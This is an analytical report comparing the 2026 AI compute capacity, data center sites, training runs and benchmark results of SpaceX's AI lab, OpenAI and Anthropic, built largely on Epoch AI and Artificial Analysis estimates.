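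OpenAI may have been moving the other way. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a shift in August 2026 from Stargate toward leasing from cloud companies, as OpenAI's data center chief left. The report is hard to reconcile with the 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased that same month. Both could be true if OpenAI wanted to stop developing sites itself but still reserve very large ones.

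### The leaders' own shortages

Anthropic was short of compute for much of the time that SpaceX trailed it. It wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and that it had underestimated its needs. A company selling shares has an incentive to say that demand exceeds supply, but the claim is more credible because Anthropic also admitted to bad forecasts and its customers had noticed the shortage.

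In late March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster during the busiest hours of the working day. On 6 May, the day it announced the SpaceX lease, it relaxed these limits and doubled the five-hour allowance for its coding tool on paid plans. Anthropic linked these changes to the lease. SpaceX's chips therefore relieved a shortage that had been pushing Anthropic's customers to look at rival products, including SpaceX's own.

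*The Anthropic Trajectory*, a blog post from May 2026, reports that customers' use of Anthropic's models through its API grew about 80-fold in a year, while the company had planned for tenfold growth. The 80-fold figure is probably one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, because You and Bye found that Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and tripling every quarter amounts to 81-fold growth in a year. Actual growth over the previous 12 months was much lower. Still, tripling in a quarter is nearly twice the 1.8-fold quarterly growth that a tenfold annual plan implies.

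According to its accounts, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026. Part of the decline came from cheaper operation and better prices, but revenue also grew much faster than the company could add chips.

The shortage had probably eased by the time Musk made his forecast. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute spending rose by nearly 80 percent, while its revenue rose by 45 percent to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slower revenue growth mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and to customers' concerns about how it keeps their data. If that is right, a lab can have many more chips than it had three months earlier and still do worse in the market.

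There is less evidence for OpenAI, and it is older. In March 2025 OpenAI restricted image generation because of demand, and Altman wrote that its GPUs were melting. OpenAI had about a third of its later capacity at the start of that year, so the episode is weak evidence about September 2026. Its revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. If its capacity also tripled, OpenAI was roughly keeping up with demand, which Anthropic could not do in the spring.

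### Research, training and customers

Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development, even while it was rationing compute to customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to serving users of Claude. Serving them therefore cost under $3 billion, or less than 19 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue.

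At those margins, Anthropic could have made more money immediately by moving chips from research to customers. It kept them for research, so its customers' shortage was partly its own choice. That spring, SpaceX did the opposite and rented out chips that its researchers could have used. Each company prioritized what it thought would be most profitable, which for Anthropic was future models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this.

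OpenAI has published no comparable split for 2026. Epoch AI estimated that about half of OpenAI's compute went to running models in 2025, but that estimate may be out of date because OpenAI now has far more business customers. Free users of ChatGPT also take up capacity without paying directly for it. If half is still about right, OpenAI had 2.1 GW for research and training in September, based on rough totals for that month. Anthropic would have had 1.3 to 2 GW, two-thirds of its 2 to 3 GW. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have had only a little more compute than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's fleet was much larger.

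The comparison assumes that a dollar buys the same compute in research as in serving customers. That may be wrong, because a lab can run a finished model on older or cheaper chips and keep its newest for training. The share Anthropic devotes to customers may also have grown after June, as it added capacity from SpaceX that it had announced alongside higher limits for users.

Research and inference compute are becoming harder to separate. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). When an agent writes code for an experiment, the chips running it are doing inference, but the work is research. A lab with a better coding model gets more out of those chips, so SpaceX and Anthropic would not have progressed at the same rate even with equal research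 capacity.

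## Outside measurements and a side-by-side comparison

Outside estimates put SpaceX third of the three companies in September 2026 in compute available for its own models, although it owned the most powerful known AI data center. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, which studies data centers using satellite images, permits, chip sales and company accounts. The estimates agree fairly well with the companies' disclosures, but Epoch takes some of its numbers from those disclosures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

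### How outsiders measure a data center

Large AI data centers produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units and their fans, then estimates how much heat they can remove using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It divides this estimate by a factor that allows for the small amount of heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, which excludes the electricity used by the cooling system.

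At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implies about 212 MW. In other cases, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch thinks about 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 900 MW could easily have 700 or 1,200 MW.

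Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

Permits can fill some of these gaps. Applications for air quality permits usually give the number and size of a site's gas turbines and backup diesel generators, but they describe plans, which can change. If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. Epoch trusts this calculation more than its estimate based on cooling, but companies rarely publish the chip count.

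Chip sales give a better estimate of the world's total computing power than of any one lab's. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among the big buyers using analysts' estimates of each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI's chips are hard to identify in such data because Microsoft and Oracle bought them.

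For labs that rent computing power, Epoch also estimates how much they have by dividing their spending by the rental price. Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on cloud computing at the end of 2024, and Epoch assumes it paid $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the spending would pay for 209,000 H100-equivalents running all year. The 90 percent range is 145,000 to 298,000, mostly because the price and the growth in spending during the year are uncertain.

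### What the Colossus figures rest on

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older site at 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the newer site at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents from June 2026. The newer site had 239 MW in October 2025 and 490 MW in April 2026. Epoch expects it to reach 1,531 MW and 1.82 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, when a third building should be ready.

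Epoch derived the 946 MW from SpaceX's prospectus, so it is not an independent measurement. The prospectus described three groups of chips at Colossus 2, with 210, 220 and "over 400" megawatts of compute power. These add up to 830 MW, and Epoch's usual 14 percent for other equipment brings the total to 946 MW. Epoch then checked this against its images, which showed enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW.

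Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a firm that tracks energy projects, puts Colossus 2's generating capacity at about 1,300 MW. Epoch assumes that companies like SpaceX need 1.4 watts in total for each watt of IT power, so 1,300 MW could run about 930 MW of computing equipment. This is good evidence that SpaceX had finished its June expansion roughly as described.

The totals for the two sites still disagree. Without the extra 14 percent, which SpaceX's nameplate figures leave out, Epoch's figures are 0.73 GW in early April and 1.13 GW in mid-June. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW at the end of March and 1.4 GW at the end of June. Both totals grew by 0.4 GW over the quarter, but SpaceX's is about 0.27 GW higher each time. SpaceX may have had more chips than the minimum in its prospectus. Epoch's total implies 440,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, while Wccftech reported more than 550,000, and the extra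 110,000 would draw about 0.2 GW.

By the end of September the gap had doubled, because SpaceX reported 1.7 GW and Epoch had recorded no growth since June. The latest high-resolution image in Epoch's August record of Colossus 2 dates from 23 June, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed 946 MW in November. Epoch's data therefore can't show whether SpaceX added the 0.3 GW it reported for the summer. SpaceX would have needed more turbines than Cleanview counted to run the added chips, and Cleanview noted that more were under construction.

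An earlier gap between SpaceX's figures and outside estimates was much larger. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch now estimates that the site was at 239 MW that week and 490 MW in early April, about a third of the 1.5 GW Musk had promised. The site came close to a gigawatt in June. SpaceX's figures became more reliable once it was preparing to sell shares.

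### The sites that serve OpenAI and Anthropic

The table shows the sites as of about 24 September 2026, combining Epoch AI's dated list with the changes recorded in its *AI data centers updates*. The power column is blank where only a figure for computing power is available.

| Site | Owner of the chips | User | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX and its tenants | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
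| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | Anthropic | 340 MW | 276,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic | | 210,000 to 510,000 |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic | | 170,000 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Anthropic | 42 MW | 59,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 421 to 618 MW | 509,000 to 764,000 |
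| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 740,000 to 769,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | | 450,000 |
| Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | | 210,000 |
| Project Osmium | Microsoft | OpenAI | | 150,000 |

Abilene has a range because Epoch raised its figure for the site from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October. Epoch labeled the change a revision rather than building progress, so the higher figure may already have been right in September. Madison's higher figure is a projection for 18 September.

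Colossus 2 had the most computing power of any site. New Carlisle passed it in electrical power in October, at 1,037 MW, but had only 818,000 H100-equivalents because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest GPUs. SpaceX could not use all of Colossus 2. Anthropic's original lease covers about 105,000 GPUs there, equal to 266,000 H100s, and Reflection AI rents perhaps another 46,000 H100-equivalents. That left SpaceX with 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at any single site. Having more computing power at one site helps with a very large training run, because chips exchange results faster within a site than between distant ones.

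Epoch AI's forecasts have been reasonably accurate. Its *OpenAI Stargate*, written when Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, predicted that the site would reach a million in the fourth quarter of 2026, which it did on 1 November. At New Carlisle, Epoch had expected 818,000 in June but didn't record them until October.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, was less accurate about Colossus 2. In September 2025 it estimated that the site's single-cluster capacity would pass Meta's and Anthropic's by the end of that month. In Epoch's data this happened about nine months later. Part of the difference is that SemiAnalysis counted buildings ready to receive GPUs, while Epoch counted GPUs in operation. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch also ranked New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

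### From single sites to whole fleets

Adding up known sites misses much of a lab's compute. Epoch AI estimates that its list of sites covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. To estimate a lab's total compute, it combines the site data with other evidence, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 GW the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch gives a 90 percent chance that this figure covers only IT power and a 10 percent chance that it also includes cooling. It then divides the power among types of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales when OpenAI was expanding. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. Because the two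 calculations have little in common, their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement over Colossus 2. For the end of 2024, they differ by about a third (384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending).

Anthropic's figure is less certain because the 1.4 GW comes from OpenAI's memo to investors, which Kim made public in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and estimates 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

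Anthropic's cloud spending suggests that OpenAI's memo did not understate its rival's capacity. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud services in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI, but OpenAI estimated in the memo that Anthropic had 74 percent as much power. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's own chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

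SpaceX has the narrowest range because the company has stated how many chips it had. The range is 587,000 to 787,000, with a median of 635,000. On these estimates, its AI lab had a little over a third of OpenAI's compute and about half of Anthropic's at the end of 2025.

Epoch has no formal estimates for September 2026. For mid-2026, it estimates that SpaceX has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, with 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI. The 1.1 million figure is too high because Epoch subtracts only Colossus 1, while the Anthropic lease that Willison quotes also covers chips at Colossus 2. Subtracting Anthropic's and Reflection's GPUs at Colossus 2 as well leaves about 0.8 million.

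For Anthropic, the sites in the table plus its share of Colossus 2 come to between 1.7 and 2.0 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based on its spending is similar. Subtracting the original SpaceX lease from the third-quarter spending in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* leaves about $25 billion a year for other suppliers. At Epoch's 2024 price range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, that would rent 1.1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Adding SpaceX's chips brings the total to between 1.7 and 2.4 million. The prices are two years old. Newer chips have since made computation cheaper, but a shortage raised rents by about 30 percent in 2026, so the errors partly cancel.

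OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the same prices, that would pay for an average of 2.3 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents over the year. If its computing power was still growing fourfold a year, it had 3 to 5 million in late September.

### How large the training runs were

Epoch AI estimates the size of individual training runs in three main ways. If a developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly precisely. It can also get a good estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. Without any of these figures, Epoch infers the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models of known size.

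Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. For example, the method estimated DeepSeek-V2's compute at 4.6 times the true figure.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Chips and training time |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores |
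| Grok 2 | 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Chips, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

In 2025, xAI had the two largest known training runs. Grok 3, released that February, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3's lead over GPT-4.5 was probably real, because even five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 would be 3.2 × 10^26, still below the estimate for Grok 3. The exact ratio of seven to one is unreliable. At OpenAI's old pace of a hundredfold increase in compute per whole-numbered generation, GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26.

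Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 51 days on 200,000 GPUs, and cost $490 million. Epoch based the hours on xAI's vague public statements about how much it had scaled up since Grok 3, so the figure could be well off. If the run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the chips averaged 57 percent of their peak speed if they used 16-bit arithmetic, which would be unusually high, or 29 percent if they used 8-bit, which is more believable.

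A summary by Epoch AI, current in September 2026, still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. This is weak evidence that no run has been larger, because labs have stopped publishing the details and Epoch doesn't apply its benchmark method to reasoning models, which can raise their scores by using more compute when they answer. Epoch also estimates that frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year. A run on that trend would have reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

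Informal estimates since then put Anthropic's Mythos, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. These estimates are based on what the hardware could do. In late 2025, a 300 MW cluster had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could together perform at most 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. Running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days gives 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the labs used a cluster of that size for 90 days on a single run.

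By the same arithmetic, the 556,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in April 2026 could have performed 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Grok 5 was in training there in May, but SpaceX hasn't published how much of that hardware the run used, so this figure is a ceiling. SpaceX still had enough hardware that spring for a larger training run than Mythos is estimated to have had, if its engineers could keep that many chips working together.

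### The three companies in September 2026

The first column of figures lists the chips SpaceX leases out under SpaceX, and the next two list them under the tenants. "Own models" includes both research and answering users.

| Company | Operating capacity | Usable for own models | Usable, in H100-equivalents | Due by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.3 to 1.7 GW | 0.7 to 1.1 GW | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 7.5 to 10 GW |
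| OpenAI | 3.5 to 5 GW | 3.5 to 5 GW | 3 to 5 million | 10 to 12 GW |
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 2.5 GW | 2 to 3 GW | 1.7 to 2.4 million | |

Estimates of SpaceX's operating capacity range from Epoch's June total for the two sites to the company's own September figure. Subtracting the capacity leased to Reflection and, under the original lease, to Anthropic leaves about 0.7 GW of Epoch's total. SpaceX's accounts and nameplate figures give 0.8 to 1.1 GW. Epoch's lower total probably missed some growth over the summer, and SpaceX's third-quarter revenue also suggests that capacity grew then.

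OpenAI's range comes from its planned spending and from forecasts. At $10 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt, the $50 billion it plans to spend would pay for an average of 3.6 to 5 GW over the year. Epoch AI reported in May that some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI was growing steadily toward that, it had around 4 GW in late September.

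The same forecast would give Anthropic 3.5 to 4 GW, more than its third-quarter spending seems to cover. Either the forecast was too high, or Anthropic was going to add an unusually large share of its capacity in the fourth quarter. Lake Mariner's jump from 42 to 210 MW on 31 October is a small example of this.

SpaceX ranks first by a wide margin if we count only the chips each company owns. If we also credit the labs with the chips they rent from cloud companies, but still credit SpaceX with the chips it leases to others, OpenAI ranks first and SpaceX and Anthropic are roughly equal. If we credit all leased chips to the companies that use them, SpaceX is a clear third. Anthropic then has about two to four times as much compute for its own models as SpaceX, and OpenAI has three to seven times as much.

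Each gigawatt that SpaceX leases to Anthropic lowers SpaceX's total by one gigawatt and raises Anthropic's by one, so the difference between them changes by two.

Colossus 1 appears both in SpaceX's nameplate capacity and in lists of sites that Anthropic uses, so adding the two would count its 276,000 H100-equivalents twice. Epoch AI's list of sites gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in September 2024, because it attaches the present user to every date. Anthropic got access only in May 2026, so the site belongs in xAI's total for earlier dates.

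The gap is narrower for research. After inference, SpaceX probably had 0.6 to 1.0 GW left, compared with roughly 1.8 to 2.5 GW at OpenAI and 1.3 to 2 GW at Anthropic. These figures describe capacity, and the sites that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60 to 80 percent of the power they could because of idle time and maintenance.

### Enough compute for 2027 and 2028

The last column of the table lists plans, little of which outsiders can check yet. SpaceX's range is its August target. OpenAI's entry is its "low double-digit" projection, which Epoch illustrates with 12 GW at the end of 2027. Anthropic's cell is blank because no published schedule shows how much of its contracted capacity it will have by then.

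Epoch forecasts only 1.9 GW of IT power in total at the two Colossus sites in early 2027. Epoch tracks a data center only after construction has started, so at least three-quarters of SpaceX's target for the end of that year was for buildings not yet on Epoch's list.

SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that SpaceX could reach 10 GW in 2027 anyway. It expected Nvidia to help pay for the chips, and tenants to pay $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt for capacity that SpaceX could deliver within three to five months. At those rents, SpaceX would recover the cost of the equipment in under a year. The rents are realistic, since Anthropic's original lease and Google's were already at about the two ends of that range. SemiAnalysis assumed that SpaceX would rent out half of the capacity it adds in 2027.

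In an online discussion of this forecast the same month, one participant concluded that SpaceX now had as credible a claim as Meta to enough compute to stay competitive in 2027 and 2028, provided it built a team able to develop good models. Google's difficulties show that this is hard even with some of the best researchers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done it. xAI's team had struggled in 2025 and then gone through the upheaval of early 2026, but the participant thought SpaceX was no worse off than Meta had been a year earlier.

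The numbers support the compute part of the argument. If SpaceX meets its August target and keeps half of the new capacity, it will have 3.5 to 5 GW for its own models at the end of 2027. OpenAI would then have two to three and a half times as much, down from three to seven times in September 2026. SpaceX would have enough to compete but would not lead in compute, and most of its capacity would arrive after March 2027, when Musk expected to be ahead.

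The forecast also assumes that SpaceX can find enough sites. It would need several times the power of Colossus 2 at sites where it can build within a year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and their suppliers are looking for power too. SpaceX may be able to outbid them for existing buildings if they prefer to build on empty land for later years, but if they want the same buildings, money alone won't get SpaceX to 10 GW on time.

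## Whether compute explains the gap between the models

A shortage of compute explains at most part of Grok's lag behind its rivals. Grok nearly caught up with the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic between April and August 2026, even while SpaceX was handing hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic. At the end of November, SpaceX's newest model was still Grok 4.7, which came out three days before Musk's forecast.

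### Grok's scores from July to October

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a closely watched ranking called the Intelligence Index. A model's score is a weighted average of its results on tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company changed the tests or the grading five times between mid-June and late October 2026, so only scores from the same version can be compared.

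| Index version | Date of scores | Grok | Leading rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 17 July | Grok 4.5: 54 | Fable 5: 60, GPT-5.6 Sol: 59, Kimi K3: 57 |
| 4.1.1 | 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Opus 5: 63, Fable 5: 62, GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |
| 5 | 27 October | Grok 4.7: 50 or less | Opus 5.5: 58, GPT-6 Astra: 57, GPT-6.1 Sol: 55 |

Two of these scores are inferred. Fable 5's score of 60 is based on a statement that three points separated the top three models in July. The limit for Grok 4.7 is based on the October ranking, in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50.

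SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that it scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3, the version from April. Within eight days OpenAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released models that scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Grok had fallen to eighth place by August, when Grok 4.6 lifted it back to fourth.

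Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives Grok 4.6's gain over Grok 4.5 as five points, although the table seems to show seven. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis had switched to better grading models and corrected errors in a test of customer service at a bank. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose from 59 to 61 without any change to the model.

Later versions of the index were less favorable to Grok. Grok 4.6 had been among the best models on three tests: the banking test, a set of professional tasks called GDPval-AA, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well models work on a computer's command line. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had dropped the first two and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a harder edition. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4 percent on the old edition, level with the leaders. On the new one it scored 20.3 percent, while GPT-5.6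 Sol scored 37.3 and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9. The near-tie in August therefore came partly from a test that was too easy to separate the best models.

Scores are also more spread out on version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. Grok trailed the leader by 2 points in August and by at least 8 in October, but the wider spread on version 5 could account for the whole increase.

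Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September. In the main table of SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it beats GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven tests but trails Fable 5.1 on four. The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released around the start of the month. SpaceXAI does compare Grok 4.7 with Astra on GDPval, where Grok 4.7 was well ahead. SpaceXAI chose the tests, and one of them, CursorBench, is named after a company that SpaceX owns.

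Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 most on the new Terminal-Bench, where it scored 38 percent to Fable's 57.9. That test makes up 10 percent of version 5 of the index, so this gap alone puts Grok two points behind. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15 percent, the difference between the two models is worth less than a fifth of a point. Artificial Analysis says panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase, to limit bias toward a judge's own family. Any remaining bias would count against Grok, which has no judge on the panels.

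Grok 4.5 scored much lower than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, although the two were within about three points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. This is probably because Epoch's index includes more mathematics, which xAI seems to have neglected. Artificial Analysis had shifted its index in June toward agentic tasks, Grok 4.5's strength. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, Grok 4.6 came close to or passed Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had already replaced that model with Opus 5.

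### The forecast by early December

Musk expected SpaceX to match Fable or GPT-6 between 24 November and 24 December, and to take the lead by about 24 March 2027. He said this three days after releasing Grok 4.7, so he presumably didn't think it matched either model. Voss (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders*, still treated it as the current Grok on 30 November. In early December, SpaceX could therefore still meet the first forecast, but it had less than three weeks left.

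A new Grok that scores about 57 on version 5, matching GPT-6 Astra, would fulfil it. That would no longer bring SpaceX level with its rivals, because by early December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra. A user had correctly told Musk that the leaders would have something better by then.

SpaceX could meet its deadline and be further behind OpenAI than it was in August. Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks after OpenAI released it. A Grok model that matches GPT-6 Astra between 24 November and 24 December would do so 12 to 16 weeks after Astra's release.

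SpaceX's releases had also become less frequent. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6. By 30 November, another 70 days had passed without a release. A long gap is normal before a much larger model, and Grok 5 had been in training since at least May. But Musk's six-month forecast required faster improvement, and SpaceX released no new model in the first ten weeks to show it.

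Musk had made a similar forecast in August, when he said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. The model took almost six weeks, and by SpaceXAI's own figures it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available in August, on two of seven tests. Axios also points out that the leading labs had more capable models they hadn't released, so public scores probably understate their lead.

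### How much of the gap compute could explain

The best evidence that compute explains the gap is that Grok improved when SpaceXAI used more of it. Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), three times as many as Grok 4.3. Grok 4.7 had an even larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. Larger models and longer training both require more compute.

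SpaceXAI also spent more compute on each answer. A task on the index cost $0.31 with Grok 4.5 and $0.84 with Grok 4.6, although the price per token (a piece of text a few letters long) hardly changed. Grok 4.7 roughly doubled the cost per task at its highest setting because it writes much more, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026). Using more compute per answer can raise a model's score by more than the gap between most of the labs. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task.

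But SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have been short of chips to serve users. Its price per token was more than 60 percent below what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it let people try Grok 4.7 for free in its coding tool. A lab without enough chips would more likely ration them, as Anthropic did in the spring, or raise its prices.

A shortage of compute alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. In early June only two labs, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI, had a model above 50 on the index, while Grok 4.3 scored 38. Ten weeks later, on 12 August, Grok was 2 points behind Anthropic's best model and level with OpenAI's. Yet the compute left for Grok was about the same in September as in March, and Anthropic's had grown, partly because it was using SpaceX's chips.

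If the whole 16-point gain from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 came from training compute, we can roughly estimate how large a gap Anthropic's extra compute should have produced. Tripling a model's size takes three times as much compute if the amount of training data stays the same, and nine times as much if the data triples too. A tenfold increase in compute would then add 17 to 34 points. At the end of 2025, when the labs were preparing these models, Anthropic had about 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceX, which would produce a gap of 5 to 9 points.

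The actual gap was larger than this estimate in June and smaller in August. The estimate is probably too high, because Grok 4.5 also had new training data, and a lower estimate would leave more of June's gap unexplained. So in the spring SpaceXAI was getting less performance from its chips than Anthropic was, and by August it had largely fixed this, at least on the tests in the index at the time.

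The compute explanation could still hold if SpaceXAI had more *useful* compute for Grok, even though its total didn't grow. That may have happened, because Colossus 2 nearly doubled in power between April and June, and its chips suit a large training run better than those at Colossus 1. The new chips could have helped with the last stages of Grok 4.5 and with Grok 4.6, but they came too late for most of Grok 4.5's pretraining.

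### People, data, age and customers

The staff explanation fits the low point in the spring, since the weak Grok 4.3 came out in April, the month after the last founding researchers left. Tony Wu had already resigned in February, and he was among the people most important to the lab's daily work, according to *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When such people leave, a lab also loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why an earlier training run failed.

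But Grok improved fastest after they had left. Grok 4.5 appeared less than four months after the last departures, so its pretraining may have begun under the old team. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 are better evidence that the rebuilt team could develop models. Any lasting damage from the departures is more likely to show in Grok 5, because a much larger model needs more new research.

The evidence for training data and methods is more direct. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reports that Grok 4.5, the release with the 16-point gain, was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Musk credited Cursor's coding data and steady gains from reinforcement learning, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. But SpaceXAI also tripled the size of the model in the same release, which makes the causes hard to separate.

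The uneven results also suggest that data helps explain the gap. A general shortage of compute should make a model somewhat worse at everything. Grok 4.7 instead led Fable 5.1 in electrical engineering, by 64 percent to 56.4, and in legal work, by 19.6 to 6.7, but trailed far behind in command-line tasks. Grok 4.5 was good at agentic tasks and poor at mathematics. Musk had said that SpaceX would train Grok 4.7 on a huge store of the company's own data, which would explain its strength in engineering. SpaceXAI picked these tests, so the pattern may differ on a broader set.

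Data could also explain part of Grok 4.5's higher rate of made-up answers. The model answered 52 percent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, up from 35 percent for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate rose from 25 to 54 percent. Artificial Analysis says this is common in larger models, which know more but are also more confident. Better training on when to admit ignorance might have prevented some of the increase, and such training depends more on method than on the number of chips.

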